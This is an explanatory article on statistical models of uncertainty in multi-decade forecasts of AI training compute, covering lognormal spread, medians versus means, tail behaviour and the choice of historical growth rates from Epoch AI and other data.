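# Statistical models of uncertainty in multi-decade forecasts of training compute growth

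## Training compute and how its growth is measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s is the unit for a chip's speed, in operations per second. The largest training runs of 2026 used roughly 10^27 FLOP.

Forecasters project training compute decades ahead because many arguments about when AI will reach some capability depend on it. They estimate how much compute it would take to train a system with that capability, such as one that could do most office work, and then work out when the largest training runs will use that much. Estimates of the required compute often span many factors of ten, so the date can be five years away or fifty, and the projection has to extend far enough to cover the highest estimates.

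The compute needed for a given AI capability can also change, because better algorithms lower it. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, argued on December 4, 2026 that compute tracks the advance of AI capabilities less closely than outsiders expect, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A projection of compute is therefore not enough to show whether there will be enough for a given capability, since the amount needed must be projected too.

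Most public figures on training compute come from a database that the research nonprofit Epoch AI maintains. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch's counting rules. The count covers a model's initial training and its later fine-tuning. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, and low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones. Epoch defines training compute as only the final run that produces the model, so the count excludes experiments and abandoned attempts. Excluding them can change the direction of a trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

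### Growth on a logarithmic scale

If training compute starts at 1 unit and grows fivefold every year, its successive values are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. On an ordinary chart, the last value is much larger than all the others. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one raises 10 to get that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. The logarithms of the five compute values are 0, 0.70, 1.40, 2.10 and 2.80. They form a straight line when plotted against time because they increase by 0.70 each year.

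A step of 1 on this scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). The yearly change in the logarithm of training compute is its log growth, in OOM a year. Two formulas cover the conversions:

- OOM a year = log10(times per year)
- doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) ÷ (OOM a year) = 3.61 ÷ (OOM a year)

If compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, log growth is 0.70 OOM a year and the doubling time is 3.61 ÷ 0.70, or 5.2 months. A doubling time of 20 months corresponds to log growth of 3.61 ÷ 20, or 0.18 OOM a year. Ten to the power 0.18 is about 1.5, so compute grows by about half each year.

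| Times per year | OOM a year | Doubling time | Growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17.5 OOM |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months | 10 OOM |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 20 months | 4.5 OOM |

After 25 years, the top and bottom rows differ by 13 OOM, a factor of about ten trillion. The bottom row, a 20-month doubling, is roughly the growth that would occur if developers stopped raising the budget of their largest runs and bought better chips with the same money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of AI chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOM a year.

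Log growth also makes it easy to combine trends. Training compute is roughly spending multiplied by compute per dollar, and when quantities multiply, their logarithms add. Epoch estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, or 0.54 OOM. Adding 0.17 OOM for chip performance per dollar gives 0.71 OOM, or a little over 5 times a year, which is close to the growth in training compute that Epoch measures directly. The match is partly luck, because the trends do not all cover the same years. Doubling times are harder to combine. Costs double every 6.6 months and chip performance per dollar every 21 months, but it isn't obvious from these figures that together they make training compute double about every 5 months.

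Doubling times are also a poor measure when growth is slow. A drop from 0.05 to 0.01 OOM a year is a small change in log growth, but it raises the doubling time from 6 years to 30, and at zero growth the doubling time is infinite. A forecast that allows for stagnation in some years needs a measure that stays finite when growth is zero.

### The present growth rate and the largest known run

Frontier models are those trained with the most compute at the time of their release. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. The training compute of these models has grown by a factor of about 5 per year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor, which is 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude per year.

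Our World in Data reports somewhat slower growth for the broader series of notable models, roughly 4.3 times a year (0.63 OOM) since 2010. Epoch classes a model as notable if, for example, it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations or had over a million monthly users. The two series include different models and start at different dates, so the difference between 4.3 and 5 does not by itself show that growth has sped up.

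The largest training run with a public compute estimate is now OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP. The previous largest was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch had listed at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, because about half of Epoch's notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

Training compute figures are often estimates. If a developer discloses a model's size and its training data, Epoch prefers to count operations. A common rule for language models is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters, all used on every token, and 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 3.6×10^25 FLOP. The other main method estimates compute from the hardware and the training time. If a developer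 trained on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days and got 40% of each chip's maximum of about 10^15 operations a second, the total would be about 4.7×10^25 FLOP. Epoch trusts this method less because the 40% is an assumption.

When neither method is possible, Epoch AI has inferred a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is the weakest method, and it is likely to overestimate the compute used by developers whose training is unusually efficient. This seems to happen in practice. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. That threshold is roughly a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong,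 the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models to have used more. A model can still be at the frontier of capability without being at the frontier of compute, and the 5-times-a-year trend describes only growth in frontier compute.

Epoch grades its confidence in each entry as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The 90% interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" figure, a factor of 10 for a "likely" one and a factor of 31 for a "speculative" one. These intervals are wide compared with the growth trend of 5 times a year.

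### Medians, means and spread

If a model gives 10^30, 10^31, 10^32, 10^33 and 10^34 FLOP as equally likely values for training compute at some future date, the median is 10^32 and the mean is about 2.2×10^33. The mean is 22 times the median and higher than four of the five values. It depends almost entirely on the largest value, which makes up nine tenths of the sum.

On the log scale the five values are 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34, so the mean and the median are both 32. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean and is the square root of the average squared distance. The distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares average 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 OOM. One standard deviation on the log scale corresponds to multiplying or dividing compute by about 26.

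A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of outcomes fall, so the median is the 50th percentile. The logarithm of the 90th percentile of compute is the 90th percentile of log compute. The same is true of every other percentile but not of the mean, as the example shows. A forecast of "average" compute is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale. The two possible values differ by a factor of 22 here, and by far more in wider forecasts.

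Epoch's error bands are easier to use as standard deviations. If errors in log compute follow a normal distribution, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. The 90% band for a "confident" estimate is a factor of 3 either way, or about 0.5 OOM, so the standard deviation is about 0.3 OOM. GPT-6 Astra's estimate is 0.27 OOM above Grok 4's. Even if both estimates qualified as "confident", the top grade, and their errors were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that Grok 4 was the larger run.

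### The forecaster's decisions

A long-range forecast needs a horizon, a drift and a volatility. The horizon is the number of years between the forecast and the date it is about, the drift is the average log growth per year, and the volatility is the standard deviation of annual log growth. The round numbers used here for illustration, which are not a forecast, are a horizon of 25 years, a drift of 0.4 OOM a year and a volatility of 0.2. If compute grew by exactly the drift every year, it would rise by 10 OOM. A full forecast takes six more decisions, and it helps to make them in order.

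1. Which series to project. The single largest run, the top five and all notable models can grow at different rates, and one developer's flagship models can even shrink, as GPT-5 did. The choice should match the requirement on the other side of the comparison. An estimate of what one training run would need calls for a series of single runs, without the experiments around them.

2. Which drift to use. Epoch's interval of 4 to 6 times a year looks narrow, but over 25 years its two ends give 15.1 and 19.5 OOM, a difference of more than 20,000-fold. And that interval describes growth since 2020. It says nothing about whether the trend will hold, or whether an earlier period with a different trend is the better guide.

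3. Which volatility to use. Part of the year-to-year variation in the data is error in the estimates. With a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM on each of two models, the measured growth between them has an error of about 0.4 OOM, twice the volatility in the illustration. A forecaster who treats all of that scatter as real variation in growth will make the forecast too wide.

4. How to link the years. If a fast year makes the next year no more likely to be fast, good and bad years partly cancel over a long horizon. If fast years come in runs, they cancel much less, and the same volatility produces a far wider forecast.

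5. What limits growth. If training costs kept rising 3.5 times a year for 25 years, a run that cost one dollar at the start would cost about 40 trillion dollars at the end. Epoch expects present trends to continue through 2030, which covers only the first few years of such a forecast. For the rest, the forecaster has to decide whether growth slows gradually, hits a ceiling or finds some new source.

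6. What to report. The median and a pair of percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th, are safer than a mean, which a few extreme paths can dominate. If the purpose is to date a capability, the most useful output may be the probability that compute passes the requirement by each year.

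## How independent yearly growth produces a lognormal spread

### A case small enough to count

Suppose training compute either doubles or grows eightfold each year, with equal chance and independently of other years. After two years there are four equally likely paths. Two slow years multiply compute by 4, two fast years multiply it by 64, and one of each, in either order, multiplies it by 16. The median is 16 and the mean is (4 + 16 + 16 + 64) ÷ 4 = 25, which only one of the four paths reaches.

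Over 24 years there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, equally likely paths. The end value still depends only on the number of fast years, k, and not on their order. A path with k fast years multiplies compute by 8^k × 2^(24−k), so swapping one slow year for a fast one multiplies the result by 4. The median path has 12 fast years and 12 slow ones, and multiplies compute by 4^24, about 2.8×10^14. The number of paths with exactly k fast years is the number of ways to choose k years out of 24, which is 24! ÷ (k! × (24−k)!).

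The average yearly factor is 5, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the mean is 5^24, or about 6.0×10^16. This is (5/4)^24, or about 212, times the median. A path with 15 fast years reaches 64 times the median and one with 16 reaches 256 times, so a path needs at least 16 fast years to reach the mean. There are 1,271,626 such paths, or 7.6% of the total.

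| Fast years | Number of paths | Share of paths | Compute relative to median | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 16.1% | 1 | 0.08% |
| 14 | 1,961,256 | 11.7% | 16 | 0.9% |
| 16 | 735,471 | 4.4% | 256 | 5.3% |
| 18 | 134,596 | 0.8% | 4,096 | 15.5% |
| 20 | 10,626 | 0.06% | 65,536 | 19.6% |
| 24 | 1 | 0.000006% | 16.8 million | 0.5% |

The 7.6% of paths that end at or above the mean account for 96% of its value. Paths with 19 or more fast years, about one in 300, account for two thirds of it.

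Sidney Redner's 1990 tutorial on this behavior, *Random multiplicative processes*, stresses how differently a long random product behaves from a long random sum. A 2009 Clark University teaching page with the same title draws on the tutorial and uses factors of 2 and 1/2. Dividing the factors in the 2-or-8 case by steady fourfold growth gives these same factors, and the mean again exceeds the most probable value by a factor of 1.25 per step.

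According to the Clark page, rare paths determine the mean, and a small simulation will usually contain few or none of them. If a forecaster simulates 100 paths of the 2-or-8 case, there is a 72% chance that none has 19 or more fast years. When none does, the simulated mean is on average about a third of the true mean. The problem is worse over longer horizons, because the chance that at least 80% of the years are fast falls from about 1 in 1,300 over 24 years to 1 in 130,000 over 48.

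### The general result

Growth rates rarely take just two values, but logarithms make the general case about as easy. If compute today is C0 and log growth in successive years is g1, g2 and so on, then after T years

- log10 of compute = log10 C0 + g1 + g2 + … + gT

With a drift of m, the growth terms add up to mT on average. Their spread takes one more step. Let a and b be the amounts by which two years' growth departs from the drift. The squared departure of their sum is a² + b² + 2ab. If the years are independent, a positive a tells a forecaster nothing about b, and the term 2ab averages zero. The average squared departure, or variance, therefore adds up across years: s² for one year, 2s² for two, s²T for T years. The standard deviation is its square root, s√T. (When fast years tend to follow fast years, 2ab averages more than zero and the spread is wider.)

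By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent variables with finite variance is close to a normal distribution, even if the individual variables are not normal. *Multi-period Returns*, a set of finance notes hosted by Stanford University, uses this theorem to show that long-run investment values tend to be lognormal whatever the distribution of one-period returns. The same holds for compute if growth is independent from year to year. If each year's log growth is also normal, the result is exactly lognormal. StatProofBook's *The product of independent log-normal random variables is a log-normal random variable* gives a short proof.

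The results a forecaster needs are:

- log10 of the median = log10 C0 + mT
- log10 of any percentile = log10 C0 + mT + z × s√T
- log10 of the mean = log10 C0 + mT + 1.151 × s²T

In these formulas, z is the number of standard deviations by which that percentile of a normal distribution lies above the mean. It is 1.282 for the 90th percentile, 1.645 for the 95th and 2.326 for the 99th, with negative values of the same size for the 10th, 5th and 1st. The constant 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of 10. The mean has an extra term because the highest paths dominate it, as the largest of the five values did in the earlier example.

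This is a random walk with drift, so a year of unusually fast growth raises the whole later path, and nothing pulls compute back to an earlier trend line. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared this kind of model with a trend-line model using cost data for 53 technologies. In a trend-line model each year's shock is temporary, so with a yearly scatter of 0.2 OOM the forecast would be as narrow after 25 years as after one, whereas in a random walk the shocks accumulate and the forecast widens. They found that the random walk's cost forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

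This evidence is about costs, so it applies to training compute only by analogy. There are reasons to expect both lasting and temporary shocks to compute growth. If a company builds a very large data center a year early, it can use the extra capacity in every later year. If a training run slips from December to January, one year's growth falls and the next year's rises by about the same amount, so the delay has no lasting effect.

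The lognormal result appeared in economics in 1931, when Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size and showed that firm sizes would then become approximately lognormal. The same condition is implicit in the formulas above, where m and s stay the same however large training runs become, and a ceiling on compute would violate it.

Economists have tested Gibrat's law mostly by comparing many firms at one time, and this evidence is of limited help for forecasting. The literature review *Gibrat's Law* reports that researchers could not reject an approximately lognormal distribution of firm sizes, but warns that new entrants in the right tail could also produce the skew. Sutton (1997), in *Gibrat's Legacy*, surveyed how studies of entry had changed economists' thinking about firm sizes. Frontier AI also has entrants, and a new developer's first large training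 run can immediately change the top five. A lognormal-looking spread of compute across today's models is therefore weak evidence that yearly growth is independent.

### The running example

With a drift of 0.4 OOM a year, a volatility of 0.2 and a horizon of 25 years, the median gain is 0.4 × 25 = 10 OOM and the standard deviation is 0.2 × √25 = 1 OOM. If the largest run at the start used 10^27 FLOP, the median at the end would be 10^37 FLOP.

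| Point in the distribution | Gain (OOM) | Compute relative to median |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 8.36 | 1/44 |
| 10th percentile | 8.72 | 1/19 |
| Median | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | 11.15 | 14 |
| 90th percentile | 11.28 | 19 |
| 95th percentile | 11.64 | 44 |
| 99th percentile | 12.33 | 212 |

The mean is near the 87th percentile, so about one path in eight exceeds it. Half of the mean comes from the top 1.1% of paths.

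The drift sets the center of the distribution but doesn't affect its width in OOM, which depends on the volatility. Raising the volatility from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the 95th percentile from 6.6 to about 290 times the median. It raises the mean even more, from 1.9 to about 390 times the median, which puts the mean above the 95th percentile. A forecaster who mistakes estimation error for real volatility can therefore get the mean wrong by a factor of ten or more.

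The percentiles are also easier to estimate by simulation. With 10,000 simulated paths of the running example, the 95th percentile has a standard error of about 5%, and the mean has one of about 14%. That sample is far too small for higher-order statistics such as skewness, which measures a distribution's asymmetry and is zero for a symmetric one. Farago and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed*, derived exact formulas for the skewness of compounded returns, and their lognormal formula gives about 2,900 for the running example. They also note that the usual skewness estimate can't exceed the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 paths can't give a value above 100. A simulation would need more than 8 million paths before it could give 2,900.

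In the example, zero growth is two standard deviations below the drift, so training compute shrinks in about 2.3% of years, and 44% of paths contain at least one such year. Such declines are plausible if the example represents the largest run released in each calendar year. The largest run to date can stay level but can't fall, so a normal distribution of yearly growth is only an approximation for that series.

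### Why the range widens while the average rate settles down

Good and bad years partly cancel, so the average yearly growth rate becomes more certain over a longer forecast, even though total growth does not. The standard deviation of the average is s/√T, which in the running example falls from 0.2 OOM after one year to 0.04 after 25. There is a 90% chance that the 25-year average will be between 0.33 and 0.47 OOM a year, which means compute would grow by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.9 a year.

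But total growth is the average rate multiplied by the number of years, so its standard deviation is s/√T times T, or s√T, which rises with the horizon. Over 25 years, the narrow range of average rates gives a total gain of 8.4 to 11.6 OOM. Compute at the top of that range is almost 2,000 times compute at the bottom.

| Horizon (years) | SD of average yearly rate (OOM) | SD of total gain (OOM) | 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median |
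|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 11 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 44 | 14 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 1.41 | 212 | 201 |

On the log scale, the distance from the median to the mean grows with T, while the distance to any fixed higher percentile, such as the 95th, grows with √T. The mean therefore moves to higher percentiles as the horizon lengthens, and it eventually passes any fixed percentile. In the running example, it is near the 59th percentile after one year and at about the 95th after 50.

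All these ranges assume that the forecaster knows the drift exactly. An error in the drift repeats every year, so its effect on the total grows in proportion to T.

### Compounding the wrong average

A natural way to project compute, compounding the ordinary average of the yearly growth factors, overstates typical growth. In the 2-or-8 case, the average factor is 5, but the typical path grows by a factor of 4 each year. In the running example, the average factor is 2.79 and the typical factor is 10^0.4, or 2.51. That difference is only 11% and would be easy to overlook, but over 25 years it compounds to the 14-fold gap between the median and the mean.

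Compounding the true average growth factor gives the correct mean, but it is a mistake to present that mean as the typical outcome. Hughson, Stutzer and Yung (2006) made this point about investment forecasts in *The Misuse of Expected Returns*, and recommended that anyone interested in a typical result estimate the median by compounding expected log growth. For training compute, this means averaging the yearly changes in OOM and multiplying by the number of years.

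Even a forecaster who wants the mean can't get it by compounding the historical average. Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2003) showed in *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean* that this overestimates the expected value, because the measured average contains an unknown error, and after compounding, an overestimate raises the result more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

Investing shows how much the choice matters at much lower volatility. Farago and Hjalmarsson considered an asset with an expected return of 7% a year, which by the usual rule of thumb doubles an investment in ten years. The median time to double is 13 years if yearly volatility is 17%, like that of the US stock market, and 22 years if it is 30%, which is typical of emerging markets. The running example's volatility of 0.2 OOM is about 46% a year in natural-log units, which are close to those investors use.

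Finance also has a common shortcut that fails badly here, which is to approximate the typical return by subtracting half the variance from the expected return. *Multi-period Returns* gives this approximation after showing that, for two equally likely yearly factors e + sd and e − sd, the typical yearly factor is √(e² − sd²). The approximation works for returns of around 10%. For factors of 2 and 8, e is 5 and sd is 3, so the typical factor is √(25 − 9) = 4. The expected return is 400%, or 4, and half the variance is 4.5, so the approximation gives a return of −0.5, which means compute would halve every year instead of quadrupling. Working in logs from the start avoids the problem.

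In laboratory experiments reported in *Hidden Skewness* (Ensthaler et al., 2018), participants earned money for judging the outcomes of random multiplicative growth. A large majority strongly underestimated the asymmetry of the outcomes or ignored it. Participants also underestimated the range of outcomes and placed the median too close to its center. The errors mostly fit a model in which people confuse compound growth with linear growth. The participants were not professional forecasters, but it still seems risky to draw the percentiles of a 25-year compute forecast by eye instead of calculating them.

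The mean is useful to an investor with thousands of small, independent bets, who could expect an average return fairly close to it because the few enormous winners would make up for the rest. But frontier training compute will follow only one path, so the mean is nearly irrelevant to whether it will reach a particular level.

### Where the normal approximation fails

When yearly log growth isn't normal, the formulas rely on the central limit theorem and are accurate only after enough years. After two years of the 2-or-8 case, a lognormal with the right drift and volatility puts the 95th percentile at 80 times the starting compute, even though the largest possible value is 64 times.

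By 24 years, the approximation fits the middle of the distribution well. With the standard half-step correction for whole numbers, the normal approximation gives a 7.7% chance of at least 16 fast years, against the exact 7.6%. It is still poor in the far tail, where it makes 24 fast years in a row about 22 times too likely. Because the mean depends on the tail, the lognormal formula also overstates it, giving 319 times the median instead of the exact 212.

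Stock returns suggest that convergence is reasonably quick for moderate shocks. Fama and French (2017), in *Long-Horizon Returns*, resampled past US stock market returns to build artificial histories of one to 30 years. As the horizon lengthened, log returns moved toward a normal distribution and dollar payoffs toward a lognormal one. Hoang (2023), in *Long-horizon asset and portfolio returns revisited*, applied the same method to stocks, Treasury bonds and bills, commodities and real estate trusts, and found that log returns were normal at horizons of 10 years or more. Random resampling breaks up any pattern in the order of the returns, so these studies show how fast independent shocks add up to a normal distribution, but not whether real shocks are independent.

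Rare large jumps slow the convergence. Suppose that in the running example each year also has a 1% chance of an extra 3 OOM of growth, perhaps because a government pays for an enormous project. Ordinary growth must then average 0.37 OOM a year to keep the drift at 0.4. The jumps raise the volatility to 0.36. About 78% of 25-year paths contain no jump and finish around 9.25 OOM, while most of the others contain one and finish around 12.25.

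A normal distribution with the same drift and volatility describes neither group. It puts the 5th percentile at 7.0 OOM instead of the true 7.7, and the 99th at 14.2 instead of 15.7. Both estimates are too low, the second by a factor of about 30. A 15-year historical record would probably not reveal the error, because it would have an 86% chance of containing no jump.

In *Extreme deviations and applications*, Frisch and Sornette (1997) studied the tails of sums and products of a limited number of random terms. They noted that central limit arguments apply only very close to the peak of a product's distribution. Farther out, the result depends on how quickly the probability of a shock falls as its size increases. If it falls fast enough, as it does for normally distributed log growth, an extreme total usually comes from many terms that are all somewhat high. If log growth has a power-law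 tail, which makes very large shocks much more likely than under a normal distribution, one term usually accounts for almost all of an extreme total.

In the running example, a gain of 15 OOM is 5 OOM above the median. If yearly growth is normally distributed, the chance of such a gain is about 1 in 3.5 million, and it would most likely come from growth averaging 0.6 OOM a year throughout the period. If yearly growth has a power-law tail, the chance could be far higher, and the gain would most likely come from 24 fairly ordinary years and one in which compute jumps by about 5 OOM. To estimate the probability, a forecaster has to judge whether a jump of that size is physically and financially possible, which can't be determined from 25 ordinary years of data.

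## Choosing a growth rate from the historical record

The drift affects a long forecast more than any other input, and past data support very different values for it. Training compute grew by about 0.18 OOM a year before 2010, while compute for frontier language models has grown by 0.70 OOM a year since 2020. Over 25 years, those rates lead to forecasts 13 OOM apart, while the 90% range in the running example, which fixes the drift at 0.4, is only 3.3 OOM wide.

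Few forecasters would treat those two rates as equally likely, but smaller differences also matter. Each change of 0.1 OOM a year in the growth rate moves the 25-year median by 2.5 OOM, a factor of about 300. Analysts have disagreed by more than 0.1 OOM a year about growth in the same decade, mostly because they included different models or started in different years.

### The change around 2010

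The largest and least disputed break in the record came around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute for about 120 important systems released between 1952 and 2022. Compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 (95% interval: 17 to 29) and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022 (95% interval: 5.0 to 6.2).

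The exact date of the break matters little. If the fast period starts in 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet appeared and many people say deep learning began, the doubling time is 5.7 months. The estimate for the slow period rests on only 19 systems, but an addendum to OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* gives a similar doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012.

Before 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most of the growth since then has come from higher spending. The old rate is still relevant because growth could fall back to roughly that pace if budgets stopped growing. A forecaster who discards the data from before 2010 and extends the later trend for 25 years is assuming that budgets will keep growing.

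Averaging across the break doesn't solve the problem, because growth was well below the average before 2010 and well above it afterward. Compute rose from about 3×10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 9.4×10^26 in 2026, an average of 0.30 OOM a year.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

The main part of OpenAI's post reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 1.06 OOM a year, or almost 27 OOM over 25 years. The sample consisted of about 15 well-known results, from AlexNet to the 2017 Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon, but warned that no one could tell from past trends how long growth would last.

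The "AI and Compute" trend stopped almost immediately after 2018. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

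To find out why their growth rate was so much lower than OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues restricted their larger sample to roughly the years OpenAI had covered. This gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the choice of years explains most of the difference. They thought that a separate group of very large corporate models had split off from the main trend in late 2015, and that OpenAI had fitted one line through both groups. Compute for the large models doubled only about every 10 months. They presented this account as tentative because the group had fewer than 20 models, which they had picked out by eye before setting a statistical threshold to match.

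Their figures also show that short windows can overstate long-run growth. For all models, growth was 1.0 OOM a year from September 2012 to December 2017 and 0.8 from then until February 2022, but 0.6 over the whole period. Both shorter trends are steeper than the overall trend because the first fitted line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts lower, at 5×10^19. Averaging the two short-window rates gives about 0.9 OOM a year, which over 25 years leads to a forecast more than 7 OOM higher than the whole-period rate does.

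The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero has also changed. In the data that Lyzhov used, GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's table of notable models now lists it at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, about 300 times lower. The new figure may leave out the simulated games that generated AlphaGo Zero's training data. With Epoch's current figures, compute rose about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compared with the 300,000-fold rise in OpenAI's title, and the doubling time between the two systems is 5.8 months. Revising this one estimate lowers the growth rate between the endpoints by 0.46 OOM a year, more than the drift in the running example.

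### Whether frontier growth slowed after 2018

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. Compute for these models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Compute for frontier models, which the study defined as those in the top ten by compute when released, grew by a factor of 5.3 a year, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7.

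The study also tested whether growth had been steady, by comparing four curves:

- A simple exponential is one straight line on the log scale.
- A kinked exponential is two lines that meet at a break date.
- A discontinuous exponential is two lines that need not meet, so compute can also jump at the break.
- A hyperbolic curve keeps getting steeper and reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so Epoch AI compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters. For notable models, the simple exponential had the best score, but not reliably: when Epoch randomly resampled the data 1,000 times and refitted the curves, each alternative beat it in 24% to 46% of the samples. For the top ten models, both curves with a break beat the simple exponential in every sample.

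| Top-ten data | Curve | BIC | Latest growth (times a year) | Over 25 years (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Simple | 239.3 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| All models | Kinked, January 2018 | 201.4 | 3.3 | 13.1 |
| All models | Discontinuous, June 2018 | 195.1 | 4.4 | 16.0 |
| All models | Hyperbolic | 276.1 | | |
| Without two AlphaGo systems | Simple | 222.4 | 5.3 | 18.1 |
| Without two AlphaGo systems | Kinked, January 2018 | 201.5 | 4.2 | 15.5 |
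| Without two AlphaGo systems | Discontinuous, August 2018 | 203.2 | 4.8 | 17.1 |
| Without two AlphaGo systems | Hyperbolic | 261.6 | | |

BIC scores can be compared only between models fitted to the same data. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and preferred a kinked curve, in which growth slowed to 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9) around 2018. It excluded the two systems because they were unusual and had so much recorded compute that they made earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. Now that Epoch lists both at under 10^21 FLOP, the fits without them look like the better guide. But the BIC scores of the kinked and discontinuous curves differ by less than 2 points, which is little basis for choosing between them, and over 25 years the difference in their growth rates compounds to 1.6 orders of magnitude.

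Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a slowdown among models with at least a tenth of the previous record holder's compute. Lohn used Epoch's data, so this isn't independent evidence, but it shows that the slowdown also appears under a different definition of the frontier. Epoch's tentative explanation was that early deep learning used little of the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly until training runs reached about 10^22 FLOP and began to require large dedicated clusters.

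The statistical case for a slowdown is weaker than it looks because the standard test treats each model's deviation from the trend line as independent and temporary. On the data without the AlphaGo systems, that test gives about a 1 in 7 million chance that letting the growth rate change once would improve the fit this much if growth had been steady. In a random walk, however, shocks last, so a series with constant drift can easily contain long stretches that look like different trends.

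The largest training run to date allows a rough check of whether drift has changed. In Epoch AI's table, the record was 5.4×10^16 FLOP in September 2010 and 6.6×10^21 in September 2016, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 9.4×10^26 in September 2026. Growth averaged 0.85 OOM a year over the first six years and 0.52 over the next ten, a difference of 0.33. With a volatility of 0.2 and no change in drift, this difference would have a standard deviation of 0.10 OOM a year, or 0.14 if each compute estimate also has an error of 0.3 OOM.

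The actual difference is 0.33 OOM, or 2.3 standard deviations. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the dates were fixed in advance, and more often if someone chose them after seeing the data. A slowdown is still more likely than not, but the odds are far lower than 7 million to one.

### Comparing the candidate series

| Series | Period | Times a year | OOM a year | Over 25 years (OOM) |
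|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.7 | 0.67 | 16.8 |
| Top ten | 2010–2024 | 5.3 | 0.72 | 18.1 |
| Top ten, after the slowdown | 2018–2024 | 4.2 | 0.62 | 15.5 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 | 0.98 | 24.4 |
| Top-five language models | 2020–2026 | 5 | 0.70 | 17.5 |
| Largest run | 2010–2026 | 4.4 | 0.64 | 16.0 |
| Largest run | 2020–2026 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 13.8 |
| Largest run | 2023–2026 | 3.0 | 0.47 | 11.8 |

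Each growth rate for the largest run is calculated from only two data points, GPT-6 Astra and the record holder in September 2010, May 2020 (GPT-3) or March 2023 (GPT-4). Epoch AI estimated the other rates by regression.

Notable models provide the most data, and their trend changes least when the period changes. Even so, Epoch AI's latest regression, on 428 models, gives growth of 4.7 times a year (4.3 to 5.2), while the text above it still lists 4.4 and Our World in Data gives 4.3. The bigger problem is that most notable models are far from the frontier, so using their growth rate for the largest runs assumes that the gap between the two groups stays constant. If the 2024 rates of 4.1 for notable models and 5.3 for the largest runs both continued for 25 years, the gap would grow 600-fold.

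The top-ten series is closer to what most forecasts are about. Epoch AI varied the cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and got growth rates between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, so the exact cut-off hardly matters, but the type of definition does. In 2022 the same researchers had classed models as large-scale if their log compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7 times a year, which lowers a 25-year forecast by 3.9 OOM.

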